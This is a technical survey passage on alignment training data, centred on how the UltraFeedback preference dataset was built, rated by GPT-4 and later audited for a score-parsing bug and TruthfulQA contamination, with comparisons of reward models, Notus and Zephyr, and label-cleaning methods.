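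When the test format was changed, the best character-trained versions of two Qwen models made the intended choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for the models trained on gambles. These results come from the best of 12 constitutions, so they somewhat overstate how well the method works. With two Gemma models, training on gambles worked at least as well as character training.

Statements of identity, such as "I am risk-averse", worked better than step-by-step procedures on all four models, which supports the first-person style of Open Character Training. The amount of training mattered more than most details of the constitution. The Gemma models barely changed for the first few million tokens and then improved sharply, so researchers who stop a replication early could wrongly conclude that the method has failed.

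Even when one model is both teacher and student, the constitution can still change the teacher's style in unwanted ways. *Constitutional On-Policy Safe Distillation* (2026) found that a safety constitution made the teacher's answers too short and too cautious, and that reverse KL made this worse in the student.

A simplified example with two kinds of answer, short and full, shows why. If the teacher gives short answers 60% of the time and the student always does, $D$ is only 0.51. If the teacher gives short answers 99% of the time and the student gives each kind half the time, $D$ is 1.61. Dropping full answers that the teacher still gives fairly often therefore adds little to $D$, while keeping full answers that the teacher almost never gives adds much more.

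The proposed remedy is to retrain the teacher on two kinds of data before distillation. The first is the base model's original answers with the safety constitution placed in front of them, so that the teacher learns to keep its usual style when the constitution is present. For the second, stronger models write safe answers with the constitution in view, judge models filter them, and the base model rewrites the remaining answers in its own words.

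## Building a preference dataset from principles: UltraFeedback

UltraFeedback is a public dataset of about 256,000 AI answers rated by GPT-4. It has four answers of varying quality to each request, and the ratings show which are better. The models that wrote the answers had a principle in their prompts, as in context distillation, but the dataset doesn't offer their answers as examples to imitate.

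Companies were already training closed models on preference data, but the public preference datasets were either small or limited to tasks such as summarization. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2024) built *UltraFeedback* to fill this gap. They had GPT-4 annotate responses to general requests in place of human annotators, as Anthropic had done with a model for harmlessness in 2022.

### Collecting requests and answers

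The pipeline starts from 63,967 instructions in six public datasets.

| Source | Content | Instructions taken |
|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | Conversations that people had with ChatGPT | 20,000 |
| UltraChat | AI-written conversations | 10,000 |
| Evol-Instruct | Instructions that a model rewrote to make them harder | 10,000 |
| FLAN | Conventional language tasks with reference answers | 3,000 from its reasoning subset, 10 per task from three others |
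| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite common misconceptions | All |
| FalseQA | Questions with a false premise | All of the training set |

FLAN, TruthfulQA and FalseQA together supply about 24,000 instructions. Cui and colleagues removed 48 instructions that overlapped with the three chat tests they planned to use, and advised others to check the data against their own benchmarks. Such checks were needed because TruthfulQA is itself a benchmark, and later versions of the dataset had to fix this overlap.

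For each instruction, the pipeline drew four models at random from a pool of 17 to write answers. Three of the 17 were commercial: GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Google's Bard. The rest were open models, often several sizes from one family, such as the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 2. Models from one family tend to write in a similar style but differ in quality, which makes it harder for a reward model to rely on style instead of quality. The pipeline produced 255,864 answers, which is four short of four per instruction, so one instruction probably has none.

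GPT-4 rated answers that included its own. Stanford AIMS Lab's *UltraFeedback* page lists average ratings of 4.50 out of 5 for GPT-4's answers and 4.48 for GPT-3.5 Turbo's. Falcon-40B and Pythia-12B tie for last at 2.60. GPT-4's small lead doesn't suggest that it strongly favored its own answers, but it can't rule out favoritism, because we don't know how an unbiased rater would have scored them.

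If all 17 models were equally likely to be drawn, about 42% of the instructions have no answer from a commercial model. The best answer to each of these comes from a 2023 open model, which is a low standard for training a model today.

### A principle for writing, rubrics for rating

UltraFeedback uses principles both to vary the answers and to rate them. Each model that writes an answer gets one principle in its system prompt. GPT-4 then rates every answer with the same four rubrics, regardless of which principle the model was given.

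The writing principles cover helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and "verbalized calibration", an instruction for the model to end its answer with its confidence as a percentage. Cui and colleagues wrote one prompt by hand for each main principle, and GPT-4 wrote ten more for each. The *principles* source file in Argilla's dataset-building library contains 45 of these prompts, with 11 each for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and one for calibration. The principles printed in the paper do not include the harmlessness prompts.

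Most of the prompts for a given principle restate it in different words. Several of the helpfulness prompts also ask for positive, engaging content, which may have made the answers more cheerful.

Cui and colleagues assigned principles to suit each source dataset, so the mix differs by source. This makes it hard to measure a principle's effect from the ratings alone. If one principle is used more often on hard questions, answers generated under it will have lower ratings even if the principle helps.

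A writing principle can also lower a rating directly. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the dataset with newer models and left out verbalized calibration because they were concerned that a judge would mark down answers that express doubt. If so, a model in the original dataset that follows its prompt and ends with "Confidence: 60%" could lose to an equally good answer written under a different prompt. They also chose among the three remaining principles with equal probability for every answer, so the choice does not depend on the source.

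The second use of principles is closer to Constitutional AI, but the two methods still differ a great deal.

| Part of the pipeline | Constitutional AI, second stage | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| Requests behind the AI labels | Attempts to get harmful answers | General instructions |
| Answers to each request | Two, from the fine-tuned model | Four, from a pool of 17 models |
| Principle in the writer's prompt | None | One, to vary the answers |
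| Standard for the judge | One of 16 principles, drawn at random | Four fixed rubrics for every answer |
| What the judge produces | A probability that one answer is better | A score from 1 to 5 on each rubric, with a rationale |

UltraFeedback's judge always applies all four rubrics. This avoids a problem in Constitutional AI, where a randomly drawn principle may not fit the request, but qualities outside the four rubrics don't get their own scores.

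### No score for harmlessness

The four rubrics cover instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, but not harmlessness. An answer with "no alignment" with the instruction gets the lowest score for instruction-following. If a user asks how to steal a phone, a refusal would score 1 out of 5 on a literal reading of this rubric, and a detailed plan would score 5. The plan could also be truthful and honest. The rubric contains no instruction to mark the plan down, though GPT-4's own safety training might lead it to do so anyway.

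Cui and colleagues did not deliberately include safety conversations, and they warn that models trained on the data may still be toxic under adversarial prompts. UltraFeedback can therefore supplement harmlessness data but not replace it, and Hugging Face and Bevan used it as a supplement in their constitutional pipelines.

*Helpful or Safe?* (2026) tested what the ratings favor by rescoring 500 random pairs from a binarized version. Two general-purpose reward models matched UltraFeedback's choice 73.0% and 74.6% of the time. A scorer trained on safety data matched it only 45.2% of the time, slightly but significantly below chance.

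The paper interprets this as trading safety for helpfulness. The result is good evidence that the labels don't measure safety. It is weaker evidence of a trade-off, because most UltraFeedback requests have little to do with safety. On those requests, the safety scores may reflect something else, such as a preference for shorter or more cautious answers. Repeating the test on only the risky requests would be more informative.

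### How GPT-4 rates the answers

GPT-4 can give the same answer different scores on different runs, so Cui and colleagues used four techniques to make its ratings more consistent.

UltraFeedback asked GPT-4 about each aspect in a separate request, so that it would not have to weigh accuracy against completeness. The requests also described what each score means. On instruction-following, for example, a 3 is for an answer that meets the goal but neglects the restrictions, or the reverse, and a 4 is for one with only minor deviations.

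Each request contained all four answers, so GPT-4 could compare them and apply one standard. However, this means an answer's score may depend on the other three. A mediocre answer could get a 4 beside three bad ones and a 3 beside three good ones, so scores from different instructions are not strictly comparable.

Finally, GPT-4 had to write a rationale for each score. In the paper's example, a user asks about the best time to take vitamin D. GPT-4 gives Falcon's short answer a 3 for instruction-following and its own answer a 4, because both lack detail. The longer answers from Llama 2 and UltraLM, a chat model from the same research group, get a 5. UltraLM's answer includes a doubtful suggestion to take large doses every week or every few weeks, but factual accuracy is scored separately, under truthfulness.

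Cui and colleagues intended GPT-4 to write the rationale before the score so that it would reason first, but the printed example mostly shows the score above the rationale. If GPT-4 also wrote them in that order, the rationale could justify the score but not improve it.

Melikidze and colleagues found that reasoning first may not help anyway. Their judge, the open-weight Qwen 3 235B, rated about 60,800 pairs with and without reasoning. They also compared printed scores with a score calculated from the judge's probabilities:

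$$s = \sum_{k=1}^{5} k\,p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability that the judge assigns to score $k$. If the judge gives one answer a 60% chance of a 5 and a 40% chance of a 4, that answer scores 4.6. An answer with a 90% chance of a 5 and a 10% chance of a 4 scores 4.9. A judge that prints only its most likely score would give both answers a 5.

| Scoring method | Preferred answer scored higher | Tied |
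|---|---|---|
| Probabilities, no reasoning | 76.7% | 0.0% |
| Printed score, no reasoning | 75.4% | 14.7% |
| Probabilities after reasoning | 73.5% | 11.3% |
| Printed score after reasoning | 73.4% | 12.1% |

After reasoning, the judge usually put so much probability on one score that the probabilities added nothing. Reasoning did not improve the printed scores either, though more than 20,000 formatting failures may have contributed to that result. It also made scoring about 15 times slower.

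The table counts ties as failures, which makes the probability method look better than it was on this test. According to the table, printed scores without reasoning ranked the wrong answer higher in about 10% of pairs, compared with about 23% for the probability method. RewardBench 2, a test for reward models and judges, provides stronger evidence for using probabilities, which scored 74.4% there, compared with 69.8% for picking the judge's most likely score. These results don't show that rationales harmed the original ratings, since GPT-4 in 2023 was a very different judge.

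### When the average and the overall score disagree

GPT-4 also critiqued the answers in separate requests, one answer at a time. Acting as a teacher, it suggested improvements without giving the solution, then gave the answer an overall score from 1 to 10. The dataset therefore includes the critiques of a critique-and-revision pipeline but not the revisions. Each answer's rating can be either the mean of its four aspect scores or its overall score.

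The two can favor different answers. Suppose a user asks for three novels by an obscure writer, with a sentence about each. The scores below are invented.

| Answer | Instruction-following | Truthfulness | Honesty | Helpfulness | Mean | Overall (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: three lively summaries, one of a novel that does not exist | 5 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 3.75 | **8** |
| B: two real novels and an admission that it knows no third | 3 | 5 | 5 | 4 | **4.25** | 7 |
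| C: three real novels with vague summaries | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.75 | 6 |
| D: one real novel and a summary of the wrong plot | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.50 | 4 |

B has the higher mean because truthfulness and honesty make up half of it. A has the higher overall score, which could happen if GPT-4 gave credit for a complete answer and missed the invented novel. A model trained on the overall scores would learn from this pair to prefer making up a title over admitting ignorance.

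Averaging does not always protect against this. If GPT-4 had also missed the problem when rating honesty and given A a 5, A's mean would have risen to 4.25, equal to B's. The mean also doesn't show why an answer is good or bad. A, which contains a fabrication, has the same mean as C, which is merely dull.

### Why there are 340,025 pairs

Four answers form six pairs, so 63,967 instructions give 383,802 possible pairs. Cui and colleagues report 340,025, about 11% fewer. They don't explain the difference, but ties almost certainly account for most of it.

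The invented example has one tie, between A and C, so it yields five usable pairs instead of six. Ties are common because the mean of four whole-number scores from 1 to 5 has only 17 possible values. The paper's training details also suggest the researchers dropped ties. They rescaled the difference between the two ratings in each pair to a range that excludes 0, and a tied pair would have a difference of 0.

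The share of missing pairs is also consistent with ties, since Melikidze and colleagues found ties in 12% to 15% of pairs with printed scores. Missing instructions cannot explain the gap, because the Stanford page lists 63,932 instructions, only 35 fewer than the paper, and those account for at most 210 pairs. Counting the pairs with equal means in the full dataset would settle the question.

### What the reward model learned

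Cui and colleagues used the pairs to train UltraRM, a reward model based on Llama 2-13B. Its loss adds a margin to the usual comparison of two scores:

$$\text{loss} = -\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) - m\big)$$

- $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$.
- $y_w$, $y_l$ and $\sigma$ mean the same as in the DPO loss.
- $m$ is the rescaled difference between the two answers' ratings.

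In the invented example, B's mean is 1.75 points above D's. Dividing by 4, the largest possible difference, gives a margin of about 0.44. If the reward model scores B one point above D, the loss is about 0.45, compared with 0.31 without the margin. The margin therefore trains the reward model to put a larger gap between the scores of answers that GPT-4 rated far apart.

The researchers tested three versions on four datasets of human choices. They had also trained two of the versions on about 410,000 pairs from three other public datasets. The table shows how often each version picked the answer that people preferred.

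| Training data | Anthropic Helpful | WebGPT | OpenAI summaries | Stanford SHP | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aspect scores and other datasets | 71.0% | 65.2% | 74.0% | 73.7% | 71.0% |
| Overall scores and other datasets | 71.0% | 62.0% | 73.0% | 73.6% | 69.9% |
| Aspect scores only | 66.7% | 65.1% | 66.8% | 68.4% | 66.8% |

These results are now mainly of historical interest, but they show what UltraFeedback contributed. WebGPT, a set of question answers based on web searches, is the only test whose dataset did not also supply training pairs. Adding the other datasets raised accuracy by 4 to 7 points on their own tests but by only 0.1 points on WebGPT. The average of 66.8% is therefore the fairest measure of UltraFeedback alone.

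Cui and colleagues say that this version beat every open baseline. It did on average, but an earlier reward model from the OpenAssistant project did better on Anthropic's data (67.6%) and on summaries (71.8%).

Aspect scores beat overall scores by 1.1 points on average, and about three quarters of that lead comes from WebGPT. As Cui and colleagues acknowledge, the advantage could come entirely from seeing the answers side by side rather than from judging each aspect separately, because GPT-4 saw all four answers together when it gave the aspect scores but only one at a time when it gave the overall score. Averaging the four aspect ratings also evens out random errors, and the overall scale had no written standard for each score. A fair test would have GPT-4 give overall scores to all four answers at once, with equally detailed standards.

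### Using the reward model on a chatbot

Cui and colleagues then used UltraRM to improve UltraLM-13B. The simplest method was best-of-n sampling, in which the chatbot writes several answers and the reward model picks one. On the original AlpacaEval test, UltraLM-13B's win rate against the older OpenAI model text-davinci-003 rose from 76.5% with one answer to 84.6% with the best of two and 91.5% with the best of 16.

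UltraFeedback also trained UltraLM with PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm in NVIDIA's tutorial, for 80 rounds of 512 answers each. The two tests other than AlpacaEval compared UltraLM's answers with GPT-3.5 Turbo's.

| Test | Win rate before PPO | Win rate after PPO |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 80.7% | 86.3% |
| Evol-Instruct | 39.9% | 57.8% |
| UltraChat | 38.2% | 64.9% |

The gains on Evol-Instruct and UltraChat are much larger than those on AlpacaEval. These two collections also supplied about 20,000 of the training instructions, so part of the difference may come from training on similar requests. The average score on knowledge and reasoning benchmarks rose only one point, from 63.3% to 64.3%, so PPO mostly changed how much people and judges liked the answers.

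GPT-4 was also the judge in all three tests. UltraRM was trained on GPT-4's ratings, so GPT-4 should rate a chatbot trained with UltraRM highly even if its ratings differ from people's. The tests also didn't correct for response length.

### Agreement with people

To check GPT-4's judgment, Cui and colleagues had three students compare 400 pairs of answers, 100 of them from UltraFeedback and the rest from the three chat tests. GPT-4 agreed with each student about 60% of the time and with their majority vote 68.6% of the time. The students agreed with each other 55% to 58% of the time. Ties counted as a third verdict, so random verdicts would agree 33% of the time.

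GPT-4 therefore agreed with a student about as often as another student did. That standard is easy to meet on pairs where people disagree so much, and three students at a university are a narrow sample of human preferences.

The researchers also compared GPT-4's verdicts on the PPO-trained chatbot with the students', using 266 pairs on which at least two students had agreed. The chatbot's average win rate was 67.3% according to GPT-4 and 64.3% according to the students. These averages are close because larger differences on individual tests cancel out. The students gave the chatbot more wins than GPT-4 did on Evol-Instruct (68.1% against 57.1%) but far fewer on UltraChat (46.3% against 61.0%). Each test had fewer than 100 pairs, so part of these differences could be chance, but they suggest that GPT-4's verdicts are less reliable on particular kinds of request than on average.

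### Rebuilding the pipeline

UltraFeedback's recipe is easy to rerun with other models. Argilla, which makes tools for building datasets, included it in a library called distilabel. Argilla's *UltraFeedback*, a tutorial for the library, has a small version that needs six GPUs with 16 GB of memory each and access to OpenAI's models.

| Part of the pipeline | Original | Argilla's tutorial | Melikidze and colleagues |
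|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to each instruction | 4, from a pool of 17 models | 3, from a pool of 6 | 30, one from each model |
| Principle in the writer's prompt | Depends on the source | None | One of three, with equal chances |
| Judge | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo | Qwen 3 235B |
| Answers per rating request | All four | All three | One |
| Ratings of each answer | Four aspects | One overall rating | Four aspects |

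The tutorial's biggest change is to replace the four aspect ratings with one overall rating, which cuts rating requests for each instruction from four to one. Argilla describes the overall rating as an average of the four aspects, but GPT-4 Turbo returns only one number, so nobody can check how it weighed them. In the invented example, GPT-4 Turbo could choose either A or B. The library also supports rating all four aspects, which Argilla recommends for a more faithful reproduction.

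This version shows the judge all the answers together but asks for an overall rating, the combination missing from Cui and colleagues' comparison. Running distilabel in both modes on the same answers would show whether rating each aspect separately helps, but the tutorial does not report such a test. Melikidze and colleagues kept the separate ratings, citing later research that found them most effective for synthetic data.

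Anyone copying the tutorial's code should first correct the model pool. Argilla lists six models, but two of the six generation steps load the same one, a version of Zephyr based on Google's Gemma. The original Zephyr never runs. If the pipeline draws three steps at random, it will include both copies 20% of the time. In those cases, the judge will compare two answers from the same model, and the dataset will be less varied than its description suggests.

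The tutorial also draws models once for each batch, so all the instructions in a batch go to the same three models. Argilla uses batches of two in its small test to keep the mix of models varied, and recommends larger batches for speed on large datasets. Larger batches make shuffling the instructions first worthwhile, because otherwise a block of similar requests could all go to the same three models.

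## Finding and repairing faults in a released preference dataset

Most people who use UltraFeedback download it and never rerun the pipeline, so mistakes in the released files end up in their models. The dataset is fairly easy to audit because it keeps all four answers to each request, along with GPT-4's aspect ratings, written critique and overall score for each answer. If an answer's critique and score conflict, at least one of them is probably wrong.

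### Harsh critiques with top scores

Argilla found UltraFeedback's best-known error while building distilabel. The company loaded the data into its annotation tool, sorted the chosen answers by score and read the highest-scoring ones. Some were plainly bad and had very negative critiques from GPT-4, yet their overall score was 10 out of 10. A quick search found hundreds of such answers, and Argilla later identified about 2,000.

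The most likely cause is that a script turned scores of 1 into 10 when extracting them from GPT-4's replies. This would explain why harsh critiques appear beside a perfect score. If GPT-4 had just been inconsistent, it would also have given many bad answers 7s and 8s.

Argilla reported the bug to the UltraFeedback project, told the Hugging Face team that had trained a model on the data, and began working on a fix. GPT-4 gave the aspect ratings in separate requests, so they can be used to correct the overall scores without rereading every critique. If an answer has an overall score of 10 but aspect ratings of 1 and 2, the 10 should almost certainly be a 1. If the aspect ratings are 4s and 5s, the 10 is probably right. Only the critiques of answers with ratings in between need to be reread.

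### How 0.8% of answers can spoil 3.1% of pairs

About 2,000 of the 255,864 answers have wrong scores. This 0.8% error rate may understate the harm, because Hugging Face's binarized version, which most people train on, keeps only two answers per prompt. According to *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025), the chosen answer is the one with the highest overall score, and the rejected answer is drawn at random from the other three.

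Suppose four answers deserve scores of 8, 6, 5 and 1, but the 1 becomes a 10. The pipeline then takes the worst answer as the chosen one, and any answer it draws as the rejected one is better, so the pair is certain to be reversed. If a developer instead used all six possible pairs, only the three that contain the worst answer would be reversed.

| What is counted | Affected, at most | Share |
|---|---|---|
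| Answers | 2,000 of 255,864 | 0.8% |
| All possible pairs | 6,000 of 383,802 | 1.6% |
| Prompts, with one pair each | 2,000 of 63,967 | 3.1% |

These are upper limits. Two wrong scores may belong to the same prompt, and a false 10 may be tied with a real one.

Choosing the answer with the highest score favors answers whose scores are mistakenly high. Scores that are mistakenly low do less damage. If an answer that deserves an 8 gets a 1, the answer with a 6 is chosen instead, which is still decent, and the best answer is rejected only a third of the time. Anyone auditing such a dataset should therefore start with the highest scores, as Argilla did.

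### Half the chosen answers changed

Without waiting for corrected scores, Argilla built a new binarized dataset by choosing the answer with the highest mean aspect rating. This changed the chosen answer for about half of the prompts.

The bug can account for at most 3.1 percentage points of that difference. The rest must come from how the two kinds of rating differ, including ties for the top score that each version had to break. Two methods that each picked one of the four answers at random would differ 75% of the time, so a 50% difference means GPT-4's two ratings of the same answers agree on the best one surprisingly rarely.

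The size of the change also helps settle a contradiction about how answers were chosen for the Hugging Face version. *Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023) describes choosing the answer with the "highest mean score", but Argilla found that the team had used the overall score from the critiques. If the pairs had already been based on mean aspect ratings, Argilla's switch to those ratings would have changed very little. Argilla's account is therefore almost certainly right, and anyone who relied on the paper's description would have misunderstood how the pairs were made.

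Pairs with a different chosen answer are usually not reversed. In an exact reversal, the old rejected answer becomes the chosen one and the old chosen answer becomes the rejected one. If both versions draw the rejected answer at random from three, each of these changes has a one-in-three chance. Only about a ninth of the changed pairs, or 5% to 6% of the dataset, would then be exact reversals.

### Notus and Zephyr

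Argilla trained a model called Notus on the new pairs. It used the same recipe and fine-tuned starting model as Hugging Face's chat model, Zephyr-7B-beta, so the preference data is the only intended difference between the two models.

| Test | Zephyr | Notus |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, win rate | 90.60% | 91.42% |
| MT-Bench, out of 10 | 7.34 | 7.30 |
| ARC (science questions) | 62.03 | 64.59 |
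| MMLU (general knowledge) | 61.07 | 63.03 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 12.74 | 15.16 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 57.45 | 54.37 |

The lead on AlpacaEval is about seven of its 805 questions. Argilla also reports that Notus surpassed Anthropic's Claude 2, which scored 91.36%, but only by half a question.

Neither chat score shows a real difference between Notus and Zephyr. Tunstall and colleagues give a standard error of 1.03 points for Zephyr's win rate, which is larger than the gap between the two models. Changing the judge can shift the score much more. In *Camels in a Changing Climate*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2023) fixed the version of GPT-4 that judges AlpacaEval, which the benchmark did not do at the time, and measured a win rate of only 86.3% for the same Zephyr model. Researchers often treat small differences on MT-Bench as noise, according to Interconnects'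 *RLHF progress*.

The gains of two to three points on science, knowledge and mathematics are more interesting, but they come from one training run of each model. A second run of Zephyr with a different random seed would show how much these scores vary by chance.

Changing half the chosen answers had little effect partly because few pairs were reversed, and partly because preference training tolerates a lot of random error. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, swapped the chosen and rejected answers in 30% of UltraFeedback's pairs and trained four kinds of reward model on the result. The models kept 93% to 95% of their best accuracy on held-out pairs.

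The reason is that random swaps make a reward model less confident without changing which answer it prefers. Suppose people who see a certain kind of pair should prefer the first answer with probability $q$, and a share $p$ of the labels is swapped at random. The first answer then appears as the chosen one with probability

$$q' = (1-p)\,q + p\,(1-q)$$

If $q$ is 0.9 and $p$ is 0.3, $q'$ is 0.66. The model becomes less confident, but it still ranks the first answer higher as long as fewer than half the labels are swapped. Shen and colleagues found that the predicted probabilities moved towards 0.5 as they added noise.

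The 94% figure overstates how well a reward model holds up, because guessing gets half the pairs right. A model that falls from 75% to 70.5% keeps 94% of its accuracy but loses 18% of its advantage over guessing. UltraFeedback's false 10s also weren't random swaps, since they always rewarded a very bad answer. Shen and colleagues' result makes it plausible, but does not prove, that a 3% share of such pairs did limited harm.

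Argilla left open which kind of rating would work better without the bug. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran a larger comparison. They trained the same 13-billion-parameter model with DPO on 60,908 UltraFeedback pairs, once with pairs based on overall scores and once with pairs based on mean aspect ratings. The model's average score across six categories of tests was 56.8 before DPO, 60.3 with the overall scores and 61.0 with the aspect ratings.

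The aspect ratings did about two points better on each of reasoning, truthfulness and instruction-following, and slightly worse on coding, safety and factual knowledge. This fits the small lead Cui and colleagues found for aspect scores in their reward models. The choice of rating seems to matter, but much less than whether the model gets this training at all.

### TruthfulQA in the training data

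The second fault is contamination, meaning that benchmark questions are in the training data. Cui and colleagues openly included all of TruthfulQA to teach truthfulness, and checked for overlap only with their own chat tests. Users of the dataset later tested their models on TruthfulQA.

Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI noticed the problem while training Tülu 2, a family of chat models. In *Camels in a Changing Climate*, Ivison and colleagues omitted TruthfulQA results from any comparison that included a model trained on UltraFeedback. Argilla then added a warning that the TruthfulQA scores of Notus and Zephyr were probably inaccurate.

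TruthfulQA's 817 questions make up only about 1.3% of UltraFeedback's prompts, but they are the whole benchmark. Cui and colleagues chose TruthfulQA partly because it comes with reference answers, which make it easier for GPT-4 to judge whether an answer's confidence is justified. A model trained on UltraFeedback's preference pairs is therefore trained on the test questions, with labels that GPT-4 may have based on the reference answers.

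It's hard to tell how much the TruthfulQA prompts in UltraFeedback raised models' TruthfulQA scores. In the 2024 comparison by Ivison and colleagues, TruthfulQA was the only test of truthfulness. Training with UltraFeedback's aspect ratings raised the score from 56.6 to 69.3, but training with 500,000 pairs from the question-and-answer site StackExchange raised it to 67.4, so preference training can evidently produce a large gain without UltraFeedback. Training one model on the full dataset and another on a version without the TruthfulQA prompts would measure the effect of the contamination.

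Two cleaned versions remove these prompts, one from the Allen Institute and one from Argilla. The table compares them with the earlier releases.

| Version | How it picks the chosen answer | Size | Known fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original UltraFeedback | Keeps all four answers | 63,967 prompts, 255,864 answers | About 2,000 false overall scores when Argilla checked it; TruthfulQA prompts |
| Hugging Face binarized | Highest overall score | About 61,100 training and 2,000 test pairs | Both faults of the original |
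| Argilla binarized (used for Notus) | Highest mean aspect rating | At most one pair per prompt | TruthfulQA prompts |
| Allen Institute cleaned | As in the Hugging Face version | Up to about 800 prompts fewer than the Hugging Face version | Relies on one overall score per answer |
| Argilla cleaned | Highest mean aspect rating | At most about 63,000 pairs | A good mean can hide one very low rating |

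The size given for the Hugging Face version comes from *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), which still used that version more than two years after the warnings. There may have been good reasons for this, such as comparability with earlier work, but it shows that publishing a cleaned dataset doesn't stop researchers from using the old one.

Repairing a dataset does not change the models already trained on it. In *TruthfulQA contamination*, on Hugging Face, the user YodelJudo asked the developers of a later model trained on the binarized dataset whether the model had inherited the contamination, and whether they would train a second version on clean data. A model card that gives the exact version of the dataset would let users answer the first question themselves.

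A subtler overlap remains after the TruthfulQA prompts are removed, because GPT-4 rated the dataset's answers and also judges MT-Bench and AlpacaEval. *RLHF progress* calls this a form of contamination that is hard to measure, and it may be another reason the chat scores of Notus and Zephyr are so close.

### Cleaning the labels automatically

Argilla found its error by reading examples, but reading all 60,000 pairs by hand is impractical. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) introduces PrefCleanBench, a benchmark for comparing 13 automatic cleaning methods. Each method flags doubtful pairs, then either removes them or flips them by swapping the chosen and rejected answers. Yeh and Li trained Llama 3-8B on the cleaned and uncleaned versions of four datasets, using SFT and then DPO, and scored the trained models' answers with a separate reward model.

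The best method overall removes a pair if more than half of six public reward models score the rejected answer above the chosen one. The table gives the average reward of the trained model's answers.

| Dataset | Uncleaned | Majority vote, pairs removed | Majority vote, pairs flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 4.109 | 4.253 | 4.028 |
| Anthropic's HH-RLHF | 6.001 | 7.287 | 7.010 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.318 | 8.478 | 3.179 |
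| HelpSteer2 | 6.509 | 6.834 | 5.458 |

UltraFeedback gained the least. In the main results, only the majority vote and two of the other 12 methods raised its average reward, and those two raised it by even less than the majority vote did. On UltraFeedback, the majority vote improved three of the five base models that Yeh and Li tried but made Mistral 7B and Microsoft's phi-2 slightly worse.

Yeh and Li also report a "win-tie rate", the share of 200 prompts on which GPT-4o judged the model trained on cleaned data to be at least as good as the model trained on the original data. The rate was above 50% for every method on UltraFeedback, including the ten that lowered the average reward. But ties count in the cleaned model's favor, so a method that changed nothing would score above 50%. The average reward is more reliable, though the six voting models and the model that scores the answers may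 share some preferences.

Removing pairs usually worked better than flipping them. To see why, Yeh and Li read 50 of the HelpSteer2 pairs that the vote had flagged. Many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions without any information about the products. Both answers to such a prompt tend to be generic or invented, so swapping them doesn't help. Flipping also makes the label wrong on any pair that was already labeled correctly.

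UltraFeedback's false 10s need a different repair, because the cause of the error is probably known and the full dataset still has the other three answers to each prompt. A developer can correct the score and pick a new chosen answer, and so keep the prompt. Someone with only the binarized file can't do this, since it contains just one of those three answers. This is a strong reason to publish the full ratings alongside the finished pairs.

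### Do the labels encode a choice of values?

The false scores and the TruthfulQA prompts are clear mistakes. *Helpful or Safe?* raises a different concern, that UltraFeedback's labels reflect a particular balance between helpfulness and safety. Scores from the paper's two general reward models mostly matched the labels, but those from its safety scorer did not.

The strongest part of the design is its use of one of the general models, ArmoRM, for the safety score as well. ArmoRM scores several qualities of an answer and combines them. Its usual combined score agreed with the labels 74.6% of the time, while its safety score alone agreed 45.2% of the time. The gap therefore comes from which qualities count toward the score, not from a difference in ability between two models. The other general model, Skywork-Reward-V2, was not trained on UltraFeedback, so its 73.0% agreement isn't just a result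 of learning from the same data.

The safety score agreed with the label on 226 of the 500 pairs (45.2%) and disagreed on 274. With 500 pairs, the margin of error is a little over four points, so the true rate could be from about 41% to just under 50%.

Two situations could produce such a rate. In the first, helpfulness and safety conflict in about 10% of the pairs, the label always favors the less safe answer in those pairs, and the safety score is random on the rest. The label and the score would then agree on 0.9 × 50%, or 45%, of all pairs. In the second, there are almost no real conflicts, but the safety score slightly favors short answers while GPT-4 slightly favors long ones. Only the first would reflect a choice between values. Checking whether the disagreement persists when both answers have the same length would help distinguish the two.

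The study also puts too much of the blame on binarization, which it describes as forcing a choice between helpfulness and safety. GPT-4 never rated harmlessness, so binarization had no safety judgment to discard. Cui and colleagues made any choice against safety when they wrote the rubrics. Binarization does settle other conflicts, such as how much weight to give honesty relative to completeness. A developer who disagrees with an equal weighting can change it using the original ratings, but anyone who wants the labels to reflect safety has to collect new ratings.

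Automatic cleaning would not help with this either. A vote among six general reward models would mostly keep labels that fit general ideas of quality. If the models all give little weight to safety, the cleaned dataset will too.

### Recovering principles from the labels

Another way to find out what a dataset rewards is to work backwards from its labels to a list of principles. *Inverse Constitutional AI* states the task as a search for the short list that best reproduces the original choices:

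$$c^* = \underset{c\,:\,|c|\le n}{\arg\max}\;\text{agreement}\big(p_o,\;p_M(c)\big)$$

- $c$ is a list of principles, and $|c|\le n$ limits it to at most $n$ of them.
- $p_o$ stands for the original labels.
- $p_M(c)$ stands for the labels that a language model $M$ produces when it follows the list.
- Agreement is the percentage of pairs on which the two sets of labels are the same.

A language model looks at labeled pairs and proposes principles that would explain the labels, so the method doesn't have to try every possible list. The method then groups similar proposals, keeps one from each group, tests those on the data, and drops any that predict the labels badly.

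*AutoRule* (2025) extracted rules from UltraFeedback itself, using a model's written justifications for the preferences. The rules favor concrete examples, headings and bullet points, polite correction of misconceptions, and code that handles unusual inputs. The only mention of safety in the 11 rules is about avoiding unsafe coding practices. This supports the view that the labels mostly don't reflect safety, though a method for finding common patterns could miss a rule that applies to few requests.

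Some of the rules also conflict. One calls for a comprehensive answer to every part of the question, and another calls for concision. If one answer covers everything in two pages and another covers the main point in a paragraph, whoever applies the rules has to decide for themselves which is better.

Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, recovered principles from three other preference datasets and applied each list of principles in two ways. In one, a judge model read the whole list and picked an answer. In the other, a model applied each principle separately, and the answer with the most votes won. The two methods picked the same answer only 73% of the time.

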